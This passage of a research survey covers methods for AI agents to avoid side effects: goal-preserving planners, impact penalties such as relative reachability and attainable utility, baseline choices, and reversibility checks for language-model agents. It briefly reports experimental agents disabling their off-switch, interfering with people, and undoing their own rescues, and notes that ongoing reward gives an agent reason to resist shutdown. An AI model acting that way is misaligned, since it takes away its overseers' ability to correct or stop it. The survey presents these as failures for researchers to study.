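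Standard planning took about half a second on every problem. Avoiding side effects took at least ten times as long, including compilation. On the ten original problems, preserving goals always took the longest, because the planner also has to find a plan for each goal on the list.

The extra objects in the last two rows are duplicates that serve no purpose. They made no difference to standard planning, but the time for feature-preserving planning rose from 7.0 to 44.0 to 163.5 seconds. The time to compile the problem also rose, from 0.9 to 10.2 to 49.8 seconds.

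Klassen and colleagues attribute this to grounding, which means writing out a separate action for each combination of objects. If an action involves three objects, doubling the number of objects in the problem produces eight times as many grounded actions, and tripling it produces 27 times as many. Compilation time grew even faster, by factors of about 11 and 55. Each new object also brings new features, and the feature-preserving compilation adds two checking actions for each feature.

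They suggest grounding more cleverly or compiling the general form of the actions directly, as Mantenoglou and colleagues later did for rules stated in advance. But the planner that solves the compiled problem may still need to ground it. In *When both Grounding and not Grounding are Bad*, Filipe and Behnke (2026) note that most planners ground their problems, which can make the problems exponentially larger. Their planner keeps actions general and grounds only part of the state description. On problems that are hard to ground, it beats the previous best methods at finding the shortest plan. The compilations need the plan with the lowest total action cost, though, so the planner would have to be adapted.

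### Where the list of goals comes from

Klassen and colleagues wrote the lists of goals by hand, with two to eight entries per problem. For each entry, a person has to name an agent and a goal and choose a weight. Preserving plans also requires a full plan for each entry, and preserving goals requires a model of what each agent can do. Listing every possible goal is impractical, since with forty features there are 2⁴⁰ sets that an agent might want to be true. Klassen and McIlraith suggest learning the common goals from experience (visitors to a library usually want to borrow a book) and keeping only the most probable ones.

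The planner doesn't protect goals that aren't on the list, and may even make them harder to reach in order to protect those that are. For example, the truck might spare the beaver by spilling its oil in front of an otter whose goal wasn't listed. Klassen and colleagues warn of this, and also point out that someone could use the same techniques to restrict other agents on purpose.

A count of blocked goals also doesn't measure how hard the remaining goals are to reach. If the raccoon has to walk ten times as far, its goal still counts as reachable. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) describes a version for reinforcement learning that accounts for such losses. When the learning agent finishes, it receives an extra reward based on how much each of the other agents can expect to gain from then on, multiplied by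 a "caring coefficient" for that agent.

In one example, an AI agent, Alice and Bob are all heading for an exit. Each of them loses 1 point per step, and Alice loses 20 points if someone walks on her flowers. The agent multiplies Alice's points by a coefficient when it chooses a plan. With a coefficient of 0, it takes the short way through her garden. With a coefficient of 1, it walks around. With a coefficient of 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces Bob to walk around too. Keeping Bob off the flowers is worth 20 points to the agent at a coefficient of 1 and 200 at a coefficient of 10, so only the higher coefficient justifies the fence. Someone has to choose the coefficient, and Bob may disagree with the choice.

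Adding up weights also ignores how the losses are distributed. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose an objective that favours people with few options. In their scheme, a person who can reach any of *k* goals for certain has a power of log₂ *k*. The power of the whole group is

*P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × individual power),

where a larger ξ means a stronger aversion to inequality.

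Suppose the two animals count as people and each can also stay where it is. Cleaning the way to the tree and the wood leaves the beaver with three options and the raccoon with one. Cleaning the way to the tree and the fountain leaves each of them with two. With ξ = 1, *P* is −log₂(1/3 + 1), or about −0.42, in the first case and −log₂(1/2 + 1/2) = 0 in the second. The truck should therefore make sure that the raccoon can reach the fountain, and the same holds for any positive ξ. Counting blocked plans led to the opposite choice, so the measure a designer uses can change what the truck should do even when everyone agrees on the list of goals.

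Heitzig and Potham's system considers a wide range of possible goals, so it doesn't need to be given people's actual goals, but it needs a model of how people behave when they have a given goal. Their paper is theoretical and leaves experiments to a companion paper.

### What happens during and after the plan

Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that their method protects only the next goal that some agent pursues, not the ones after that. By this measure, a robot that uses eleven of the twelve eggs in a kitchen has not stopped anyone from making an omelette, because the next agent can still make one.

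Their method also ignores changes that the robot undoes before it finishes. Klassen and McIlraith give the example of leaving the front door open during a trip to the shops and locking it on return. Nothing has changed by the end, but anyone could have walked in during the trip. They define an alternative measure that adds up the changes after every action, which would favour shutting the door on the way out. They did not work out how to compute plans for it.

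Another limitation is that nobody else acts while the robot carries out its plan. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated an assistant helping one user on a 5 × 5 grid while a bystander pursued its own goals. They measured how strongly the bystander's actions influenced the state three steps later and compared this with the bystander's influence when the assistant acted at random.

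The bystander lost influence in 27% to 96% of the generated layouts, depending on the assistant's abilities and objective. The rate was highest when the assistant inferred the user's goal and could freeze the bystander for three steps at a time. Because freezing is temporary, counting reachable goals at the end would not detect it.

Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to increase the influence of both people equally. They tested it on 106 layouts in which an assistant trained only for the user's influence had reduced the bystander's. The bystander's influence rose in 52% of them and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user's reward fell significantly. The researchers think there is no correct answer about whom to prioritise, which is also the difficulty with the weights and the caring coefficients.

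### Models learned from data

If the wildlife model had no features for oil, the direct route would appear harmless to the animals. In their paper on learned planning models, Klassen and colleagues argue that learning from data makes incomplete goals more likely but also gives planners more ways to handle them.

People who build a model by hand have to think about what is in the room, which may remind them of the vase. They also learn what each feature means. Someone who uses a learned model may not know how small an object must be for the model to classify it as "small", and so may state the wrong goal. Learned models may also lead more untrained people to use planners, and software may turn their everyday requests into formal goals, so more people may rely on the planner to have common sense.

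A planner can keep track of features that the user has never heard of, but only if the learning program records more effects of each action than the task requires. Klassen and colleagues call for more work on this. They also propose safety benchmarks for classical planning, because the standard competition problems assume that the stated goal is complete.

They had no learned models to test this on, and wrote the relevant features into their examples by hand. The storage results suggest that keeping track of many features would be slow, since tripling the number of objects made feature-preserving planning take 23 times as long. A model with thousands of features would also record many changes that nobody minds, which is a reason to count blocked goals or plans instead. People who choose among several plans might notice effects that the model can't represent, but choosing takes more of their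 time.

### Changes in what people believe

A robot can also harm people by changing what they know or believe. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) defines an epistemic side effect as a change in an agent's knowledge or beliefs that the objective does not specify. The robot may create a false belief or leave someone not knowing where things are. Even a true belief can be unwelcome, for example if the robot gives away a surprise party.

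In one experiment, a robot cooks a meal in a kitchen with a wet floor. The next person to come in can't see that the floor is wet, but can see a warning sign. If the robot takes its shortest path, it knocks the sign over, and the person believes the floor is dry, slips and loses 10 points. The way to the fridge is still open, so counting blocked goals would not detect the problem.

To prevent this, the researchers give the robot an extra reward for leaving the person well off. They calculate this reward from the final state and everything the person has observed, because those observations determine what the person will do. The robot loses 2 points by walking around the sign. The person would lose 10 points by falling, and the robot's reward multiplies that loss by 4.01, so the robot walks around.

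For comparison, they trained a robot with the same kind of extra reward but assumed that the person could see everything. This robot knocked the sign over, since a person who can see the wet floor doesn't need a sign.

The robot needs an estimate of how the person will act and how well that will turn out. In the experiments, the researchers wrote the person's possible policies by hand. An earlier workshop paper by the same three researchers, *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)*, suggests that the robot could instead simulate the person by sampling things the person might want, working out how someone with those wishes would act, and estimating the results. This assumes that the robot knows what the person can observe and that both have equivalent actions available. Even then, the robot is not penalized for causing a false belief that never leaves the person worse off, although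 many people would object to being misled at all.

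## Penalising the loss of future options

The planners in the last section protect only the goals that someone has listed. Other methods need no list because they protect the agent's own future options. Breaking the vase rules out every later task that involves it, so an agent that keeps its options open will tend to leave the vase alone, whatever people want it for.

Most of this work uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy by trial and error from rewards. The designer subtracts an impact penalty from the task reward:

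total reward = task reward − λ × *d*(current state, baseline state)

Here *d* measures how much the agent has lost compared with the baseline, and λ is the penalty weight.

### Three ways to measure lost options

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, start from how easily an agent can get from one state to another. If the best policy takes *N* steps to get from *x* to *y*, the reachability *R*(*x*; *y*) is the expected value of γᴺ, where γ is at most 1. With γ = 1, it is simply the probability of ever getting there. Relative reachability is the average loss over all states:

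*d* = (1/|*S*|) Σ max(*R*(baseline; *s*) − *R*(current; *s*), 0), summed over all states *s*

For example, suppose a robot drives on a grid with two rows of three squares. It starts at the top left, and its goal is at the top right. A vase stands in the top middle square and breaks if the robot drives onto that square. The route over the vase takes two moves, and the detour along the bottom row takes four.

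The robot can be on any of five squares while the vase is intact and on any of six once it is broken, which makes eleven states. The robot can reach all eleven from the start but only six after breaking the vase. With γ = 1 and the start as the baseline, the penalty is 5/11 (about 0.45) for the shortcut and 0 for the detour.

An older approach checks only whether the agent can still return to its starting state. Any irreversible change incurs the full penalty, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. If the task requires an irreversible step, the penalty no longer discourages the agent from taking more.

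The future-task reward turns the same idea into a bonus. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) suppose that the agent will get a second task after the current one, which is to reach a state drawn at random. The bonus is

β × *D* × Σ *F*(*i*) × E[γ^*Nᵢ*], summed over the possible tasks *i*

*F*(*i*) is the probability of task *i* (here 1/|*S*|), *Nᵢ* is the number of steps it would take, and β is the importance of future tasks. *D* is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. With γ close to 1, the detour in the grid ends with a bonus of about β and the shortcut with about 6β/11, so the difference is again about 5/11 of β.

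*Anticipatory Planning* (2023) applies a similar idea to a robot that moves blocks. Its planner adds the expected cost of future tasks to the cost of the current one. In one example, an ordinary planner moves a block out of the way onto the blue region, which the next task needs. The anticipatory planner puts it on the white region instead, at a small extra cost.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces the states with a set of auxiliary rewards, which the agent never actually tries to earn. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, compare each action *a* with doing nothing (∅):

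penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)|, summed over the auxiliary rewards *i*

total reward = task reward − λ × penalty(*s*, *a*) / Σ *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)

*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) is the total discounted reward *i* that the agent could collect by taking action *a* now and acting as well as possible afterwards. Suppose there are two auxiliary rewards in the grid. One pays 1 point for each step in which the vase is intact, and the other pays 1 point for each step the robot spends at the top right. With a discount of 0.9, the values for the first move are:

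| Auxiliary reward | Do nothing | Move right (breaks the vase) | Move down |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vase intact | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Robot at top right | 7.29 | 8.10 | 6.56 |
| Penalty divided by scale | 0 | 0.57 | 0.04 |

Adding up the later moves gives 0.68 for the shortcut and 0.18 for the detour. If the robot earns 1 point for reaching the goal and loses 0.1 for each move, it takes the detour when λ is between about 0.4 and 3.3. At lower values it breaks the vase, and at higher values it stays where it is.

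All three methods measure only what the agent itself can still do, a criticism that *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes of future-task rewards and AUP. A robot that locks a door and keeps the key loses no options, even though everyone without a key can no longer use the door. Counting the goals that other agents can no longer achieve, as in the previous section, would detect this.

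*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a justification for protecting an agent's options when the agent starts with an imperfect objective and learns the true one later. The agent's best policy balances the reward it can earn now against its ability to carry out a range of future tasks. This supports penalising the loss of options where people will correct the agent's objective and the same agent will then carry out the corrected task.

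### Choosing a baseline

The starting-state baseline is the state the agent began in. The inaction baseline is the state that would exist now if the agent had done nothing from the start. The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would exist if it had done nothing instead of its last action.

To compare them, suppose the top middle square of the grid is a conveyor belt that carries an object away after three steps unless the robot presses a switch to stop it. In one version, the object is a sandwich on its way to a hungry person, and the robot has an unrelated task. In the other, the object is a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the robot earns its reward for stopping the belt.

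The figures in the table cover the same eleven arrangements of robot and object, with γ = 1. They include gains in reachability as well as losses, just as AUP counts both for its auxiliary rewards. The stepwise row is for a robot that predicts what the belt will do next.

| Baseline | Robot lets the person have the sandwich | Robot stops the sandwich | Robot saves the vase and leaves it | Robot saves the vase, then breaks it |
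| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting state | 5/11 at every later step | 0 | 0 | 5/11 at every later step |
| Inaction | 0 | 5/11 at every later step | 5/11 at every later step | 0 once the vase is broken |
| Stepwise inaction | 0 | 5/11 once | 5/11 once | 5/11 twice |

With the starting-state baseline, the robot avoids the penalty by keeping the sandwich from the person, which is called interference. With the inaction baseline, the robot can collect its reward for saving the vase and then break it without penalty, because the vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing. This is called offsetting. The stepwise baseline gives the robot no reason to do either.

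Krakovna and colleagues found both problems in experiments with conveyor belts. With the starting-state baseline, agents using relative reachability or attainable utility took a dish of sushi off the belt before a person could eat it. With the inaction baseline, most versions of the penalty led agents to rescue a vase and put it back on the belt. Relative reachability avoided this when it counted only losses and used γ = 1, because an agent holding an intact vase can still break it and so has lost no options.

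Turner and colleagues tested seven agents on five small grids, and only the full version of AUP passed all five. With the starting-state baseline, the agent stopped a pallet on its way to a person. With the inaction baseline, it put a rescued vase back on the belt. When the penalty counted only losses, the agent disabled its off-switch, because staying switched on increases what it can do and gains were not penalised. Counting gains as well prevents this, but Krakovna and colleagues note that it can also discourage changes people would welcome.

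The stepwise baseline can also fail, by leaving an agent no reason to prevent delayed harm from its earlier actions. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper, an agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent incurs a penalty for the vase when it opens the door. After that, the baseline includes the broken vase, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. Under the inaction baseline, the agent has a reason to close the door, because the vase would still be intact if the agent had stayed at home.

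The 2020 paper therefore returns to the inaction baseline and relies on the task reward to prevent bad offsetting. If the agent earns reward for every state in which the vase is safe, not just for rescuing it, the agent has an incentive to leave the vase off the belt.

### From all pairs of states to one auxiliary reward

Computing relative reachability exactly requires a value for every pair of states. The grid has 121 pairs, but a model with forty yes/no features has 2⁸⁰ such pairs, or about 10²⁴. Krakovna and colleagues say the exact measure isn't tractable beyond simple grids, and suggest using a set of representative states instead.

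AUP needs only one *Q*-function for each auxiliary reward. Turner and colleagues found that five randomly generated rewards were enough to prevent the side effect in one of their grids. They suggest that the values of different rewards are correlated, so that an action that reduces one tends to reduce others.

The eleven-state grid shows why a few random rewards can work. If each reward assigns an independent random number to every state, and travel time is ignored, the best state under a given reward has a 5/11 chance of being one with an intact vase. Breaking the vase makes all such states unreachable. With five random rewards, the chance that breaking the vase rules out the best state for at least one of them is 1 − (6/11)⁵, or about 95%.

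But the loss becomes tiny in larger worlds. If the numbers are uniform between 0 and 1, the best of eleven averages 0.92 and the best of six averages 0.86. With forty features, breaking the vase halves the number of reachable states but lowers the best reachable value by only about a trillionth on average. Random numbers for individual states are therefore unlikely to be useful at that scale, and the auxiliary rewards need some structure.

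For future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate how quickly the agent could get from any state to any goal. The network learns from a sample of states, so the program doesn't have to list them all. They tested it in small grids, including puzzles where the agent collects coins and may push boxes into places it can't retrieve them from. The table shows the average number of side effects per episode, except in the sushi column, which counts interference.

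| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | One box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Return to the starting state | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, exact, inaction baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, neural network, inaction baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

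The exact method worked perfectly with fewer than three boxes but ran out of memory at three. The network could handle three boxes, but the agent still caused about a third as many side effects as it did without the extra reward.

The largest early test used SafeLife, a set of game worlds based on Conway's Game of Life. Cells on a grid live or die depending on how many live neighbours they have, so a small disturbance can spread. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced the benchmark, noted that impact measures needed more work before researchers could apply them to worlds this large and changeable. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then applied AUP to SafeLife worlds with billions of states.

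Their agent earned reward for creating grey cells in marked areas or for removing red cells. The reward ignored the green patterns on the grid. The researchers scored side effects by comparing how the green cells looked at the end with how they would have looked without the agent.

The agent used a single auxiliary reward, and no person chose what it should measure. Training had three stages:

1. The agent moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what it saw into one number. That number became the auxiliary reward.
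2. For the next million steps, the agent learned how much of this reward it could obtain from different situations.
3. For the last 3.9 million steps, it learned the real task with the AUP penalty, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

The next table compares the results with those of an agent trained by the same algorithm without a penalty. The timings above differed slightly for two of the tasks.

| Task | Side effects compared with no penalty | Task reward |
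| --- | --- | --- |
| Create grey cells, few green patterns | 28% | higher |
| Create grey cells, many green patterns | 63% | lower |
| Create grey cells while new yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |

Training took about 8 GPU-hours per run instead of 6, a far smaller increase than the classical planners in the last section needed. A simpler penalty on every changed cell prevented more side effects than AUP on some of the static tasks, but an agent trained with it usually earned no reward when new cells appeared at random.

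These results show that the computation need not grow with the number of states, but they don't guarantee that the agent will avoid any particular side effect. Turner and colleagues tested the agents in the same worlds used for training, and side effects tended to increase when training covered more worlds. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards worked worse than using one, although more rewards had helped in the small grids. This surprised the researchers, who could not fully explain it.

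### Choices that remain with people

None of these agents consults a person while it works, but the designer still has to choose a baseline, a measure of loss and a penalty weight. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, find problems with all three.

Doing nothing is not always a safe baseline. An agent driving a car on a motorway would probably crash if it did nothing. Krakovna and colleagues had already noticed that this agent would not be penalised for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. In their 2020 paper, they argue that the baseline only has to represent what happens by default, since the agent is not responsible for outcomes it didn't cause. This is convincing for the sushi example but less so for the car, because an agent that is already driving is responsible for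 what happens if it stops steering.

Lindner and colleagues also reject the 2020 solution to offsetting. A reward large enough to keep the task done may also lead the agent to ignore later side effects. Some tasks have no clear moment of completion, and an agent that goes on earning reward has a reason to resist being switched off. They suggest using a causal model to work out which later events result from completing the task. The agent would then leave those events alone but could undo its other effects, such as the open door. They describe this method only for tasks with a definite goal state, and someone has to supply the causal model.

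In a chaotic world, almost any action changes the future, so an agent that can predict how its movements affect the weather would incur a penalty for every step. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the agent's actions, averaged over all other disturbances, but they knew of no method that did this.

The measure of loss also has to distinguish good changes from bad ones. In the main example, an agent runs a chemical plant and incurs a penalty for each kilogram of waste. It may choose a reaction that produces a small amount of poison over one that produces a large amount of oxygen, and no value of λ corrects this. Suitable auxiliary rewards could, but to choose them the designer would have to know which substances are harmful. The designer would then be specifying side effects again, which the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

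A good penalty weight λ can be hard to find even when one exists. Turner and colleagues suggested in 2019 that a designer could start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues reply that a fixed step size may skip the useful range. In the six-square grid, a designer who starts at 3.5 and divides by ten goes straight from a robot that never moves to one that breaks the vase. In SafeLife, the agent became more cautious when the final λ was 0.5 instead of 0.1, and at higher values it stopped moving. The designer can instead directly set a slack, which is how much task performance people will give up.

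Lindner and colleagues also propose that the agent ask the designer for feedback when an action's penalty is high. The agent would then ask only about actions with a large impact, and the designer could approve the harmless ones.

### Language-model agents

Language-model agents work with systems such as a company's email and databases, whose possible states nobody can list. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that research on these agents has mostly looked for risky actions during evaluation. Some work from 2026 instead adapts impact penalties and reversibility checks to deployed agents.

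Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the form of AUP but replace its *Q*-functions with scores from other models. The agent proposes several actions, and each overseer *i* gives every action a score *qᵢ*. The program then picks the action with the highest value of

usefulness − λ × Σ |*qᵢ*(action) − *qᵢ*(baseline action)|

The program also adjusts λ after every step:

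new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

Here α is the rate of violations that people will accept, η is a step size, and the loss is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.1, one violation raises λ by 0.09 and each step without one lowers it by 0.01, so λ has no net change when one step in ten is a violation. Under the paper's assumptions, which include a baseline action that never causes a loss, the average loss over a long run can't exceed α.

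They tested this on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text games with moral choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the options for harm, honesty and similar concerns. The table shows averages over ten 100-step runs of one game.

| Setting | Violations | Game reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always take the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
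| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

People no longer have to guess λ, but they have to choose α, the overseers and a baseline action. The method also needs something to detect violations after each step, which in this experiment was a language model. The baseline was the action with the fewest violations. Overman and Bayati warn that the method controls a long-run rate and is less suited to rare catastrophes, since λ rises only after the harm has happened.

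*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) directly checks whether an agent can undo an action, using a hand-written description of how each tool's effects can be reversed. Before a tool call, the program looks for a sequence of calls that would undo it and gives each step a score between 0 and 1. An exact reversal keeps the full weight that the description's author assigned, a partial remedy loses some of it, and an irreversible effect scores 0. The sequence gets the score of its weakest step, and the program blocks the original call if this is below 0.8. For example, if cancelling a booking incurs a fee that the description's author counts as a 30% loss, the score is at most 0.7 and the agent can't make the booking.

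The search needs only these descriptions and the current state, so it avoids comparing all pairs of states. Kang and colleagues tested the program with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Average task reward rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. On the airline tasks, four weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the two strongest lost 0.07 and 0.12. Five of the six models did worse on the shop tasks. Task reward doesn't measure how much harm the program prevented.

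*Revisable by Design* (2026) classifies actions in a similar way and defines a reversibility ratio for a whole task. The ratio depends on the tools available and is known before the agent starts. Such classifications rely on judgements that people may dispute. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) labelled 536 tools on a five-level scale, from calls that only read data to calls whose effects nobody can undo, such as sending content to outsiders. When one of the two researchers reviewed a sample with AI assistance, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft labels, and 67 were higher. Some disagreements were about who must be able to undo the action and whether an outsider might already have seen the result.

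They also found that undoing an action can cause damage. In one test, an agent had created a database table, and someone else had since added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its starting state, so the recovery was perfect when measured against that state, but it also erased the other person's work.

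## Asking one question to improve a safe plan

An impact penalty discourages changes that close off options, whether or not anyone minds them. The person who set the task often knows whether they mind, so the planner can ask. Asking about every feature would be tedious, so the planner has to work out which answers would help most. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) presents a way to choose a single question about at most *k* features when the planner already has a safe plan but could do better with more permissions.

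Their planner has a complete model of the world but doesn't know which changes the person accepts. It sorts the features into three groups:

- free features, which it knows it may change, such as its own position;
- locked features, which it knows it must not change, such as the state of a priceless vase;
- unknown features, which nobody has told it about.

The planner treats every unknown feature as locked until the person says otherwise, whereas Weld and Etzioni's planner may change anything that no rule protects. If the person forgets to mention the vase, Weld and Etzioni's planner may break it, while this one takes a longer route.

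### A linear program that forbids changes

Zhang and colleagues find the best safe policy with a linear program. It has a variable *x*(*s*, *a*) for each state and action, which is the expected number of times the robot takes action *a* in state *s*, with later visits discounted by γ. The program maximises the total reward

Σ *x*(*s*, *a*) *r*(*s*, *a*), summed over all states and actions,

under two constraints:

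1. For every state *s′*, Σ *x*(*s′*, *a*) = start(*s′*) + γ Σ *p*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *x*(*s*, *a*), where start(*s′*) is 1 for the initial state and 0 for all others.
2. *x*(*s*, *a*) = 0 for every action in every state where a locked or unknown feature differs from its initial value.

The first constraint keeps the visit counts consistent, so the robot can be in a state only if it started there or arrived from another one. The second forbids the unwanted changes. To turn the solution into a policy, the planner divides each *x*(*s*, *a*) by the total over all actions in *s*, which gives the probability of taking action *a* in that state.

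The ban applies at every step, so the robot can't open a locked door even if it shuts the door again. The ban also covers unlikely accidents, so the program rules out pushing a box if the push has even a one-in-a-million chance of scratching a locked wall. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, suggest that when outcomes are uncertain, the designer could instead limit the expected number of visits to unsafe states.

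This linear program, like those for ordinary MDPs, grows exponentially with the number of features. With forty yes/no features and five actions, it has about 5.5 trillion variables.

The ban removes much of this work. If thirty of the forty features are locked or unknown, the robot can only be in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, and the planner can discard the rest before it starts. But to choose a question, the planner has to work out what it would do with permissions it doesn't have yet, so it has to consider the discarded states again.

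### Which features are worth asking about

In the main example, a robot has to cross a building and turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet and dirties it. Otherwise the robot can go through door d1, which is already open, get past some boxes and open door d2. The fastest way past the boxes is to move box b1, moving box b2 takes longer, and walking round them all takes longest. The boxes may contain fragile things, and only the person knows what is in them. There is also a third box, b3, and a third door, d3.

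The carpet, the boxes and the doors make seven unknown features, and the person might want to lock any of 2⁷ = 128 combinations of them. An algorithm called DomPolicies avoids planning for each one. It first plans with none of the unknown features locked and notes which of them the plan changes. It then locks those features, plans again, and adds any newly changed features to its list. It continues until it has dealt with every combination of the features on the list. In the room, it has to solve five planning problems:

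| Locked | Best plan | Unknown features changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| nothing | cross the carpet | carpet |
| carpet | move b1, open d2 | b1, d2 |
| carpet, b1 | move b2, open d2 | b2, d2 |
| carpet, d2 | none | none |
| carpet, b1, b2 | walk round the boxes, open d2 | d2 |

Zhang and colleagues call a policy dominating if it is best for at least one combination of locked features. An unknown feature is relevant if some dominating policy changes it. Here the relevant features are the carpet, b1, b2 and d2. Box b3 and door d3 never appear in the last column, so the robot has no reason to ask about them.

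We can drop b3 without ever planning with it locked, because locking it would not rule out the best plan. Suppose the person locks b3 and the carpet. The best plan with only the carpet locked moves b1 and leaves b3 alone, so it is still allowed, and still the best, when b3 is locked too. The same argument works for any feature that none of the plans change, and Zhang and colleagues use it to prove that DomPolicies finds every dominating policy.

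The four relevant features have 16 combinations, and the algorithm skips 11 of them. It can skip a combination that includes everything locked in an earlier problem and nothing that the earlier plan changed, because the answer would be the same:

- Seven combinations leave out the carpet and lock something else. The plan that crosses the carpet is still the best for all of them.
- One combination locks the carpet and b2. The plan that moves b1 is still the best.
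- Three combinations lock the carpet, d2 and at least one box. No plan exists with just the carpet and d2 locked, so locking more can't produce one.

In the worst case, the algorithm can't skip any combination of relevant features and must solve one linear program for each. The number of programs therefore grows exponentially with the number of relevant features, regardless of how many features are unknown. A building with forty unknown features needs at most 16 programs if four are relevant, 1,024 if ten are, and 1.1 trillion if all forty are. Some layouts need far fewer programs. If each of *n* carpets lies on a separate route, the algorithm needs only *n* + 1, because it locks the carpet on the best route, then also the one on the second-best route, and so on.

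A single program may still be too large to solve. The first is the largest because it leaves all the unknown features open to change.

### Choosing the question

Once the robot knows the relevant features, Zhang and colleagues let it interrupt the person once, before it moves, to ask about at most *k* of them rather than all. The person says whether the robot may change each feature it asks about. For *k* = 2, the robot might ask about boxes 1 and 2 and learn that it may move box 1 but not box 2.

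The method needs a safe plan to fall back on. In the room, every route changes something that the robot may not be allowed to change, so it has no safe plan until it gets a permission. Zhang and colleagues took up this case in their 2020 paper. If the person has already allowed the robot to open d2, it can safely walk round the boxes, and the remaining question is whether it may take a shortcut.

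The planner doesn't know how likely the person is to say yes, so it compares questions by their worst case. Let *u*(*q*, *c*) be the value of the best safe policy after the robot asks about the features in *q*, if *c* is the set of features the person would really allow it to change. The maximum regret of *q* is the most that the robot could lose by asking *q* instead of some other question *q′* of the same size:

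regret(*q*) = max over *q′* and *c* of [ *u*(*q′*, *c*) − *u*(*q*, *c*) ]

The minimax-regret question is the one with the lowest maximum regret.

This example adapts one from slides by Zhang and colleagues. Three carpets lie between the robot and the switch, and *k* = 2. The best route crosses carpets 1 and 2 and has a cost of 0. The cost is 1 for a route that crosses only carpet 1, 10 for one that crosses only carpet 3, and 20 for one that avoids all the carpets.

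| The robot asks about | Worst case for this question | Cost after asking it | Cost after the best other question | Maximum regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| carpets 1 and 2 | only carpet 3 is free | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| carpets 1 and 3 | carpets 1 and 2 are free | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| carpets 2 and 3 | carpets 1 and 2 are free | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The robot should ask about carpets 1 and 3, even though the best route crosses carpets 1 and 2. Permission for carpet 2 would save at most 1, while permission for carpet 3 would save 10 if the person refused carpet 1.

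This cautious choice isn't always the best on average. Suppose the person would allow each carpet independently with probability *p*. Asking about carpets 1 and 2 saves an extra 1 if both are free, which has probability *p*². Asking about carpets 1 and 3 saves an extra 10 if carpet 1 is locked and carpet 3 is free, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*). The second question is better on average when *p* is below 10/11, or about 91%.

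### Shortening the search

Finding the minimax-regret question directly from its definition takes a lot of computation. With ten unknown features, all relevant, and *k* = 4, there are 210 possible questions. The planner would have to compare each with 210 alternatives under 1,024 possible sets of permissions, which is about 45 million comparisons.

Most of these are unnecessary. In the worst case for a question, the person allows exactly the changes that some better plan needs, and DomPolicies has already found the relevant plans, which are the dominating policies. For each question, the planner therefore only has to check the dominating policies that change at most *k* unknown features. It compares each policy's value with the best value it could achieve if the person allowed only the policy's changes that are included in the question. The policy with the largest difference is the worst-case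 policy for that question.

This still leaves 210 questions to evaluate. Zhang and colleagues proved two results that reduce this number and used them in an algorithm called MMRQ-*k*.

The first result lets the search skip some relevant features. The algorithm starts with one question and puts its features in a pool. It finds the question's worst-case policy, adds the features that this policy changes, and then does the same for other questions built from features in the enlarged pool. Once the worst-case policy for every such question changes only features already in the pool, the pool is a sufficient feature set, and the best question built from it is the best overall.

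Suppose there are ten routes with one carpet each, numbered from best to worst, and *k* = 2. If the robot asks about carpets 1 and 2, the worst case is that both are locked and carpet 3 is free, so the algorithm adds carpet 3 to the pool. The worst case is on route 2 if the robot asks about carpets 1 and 3, and on route 1 if it asks about carpets 2 and 3. Neither question adds a new carpet, so the algorithm can stop after evaluating 3 of the 45 possible questions. The best question is about carpets 1 and 2.

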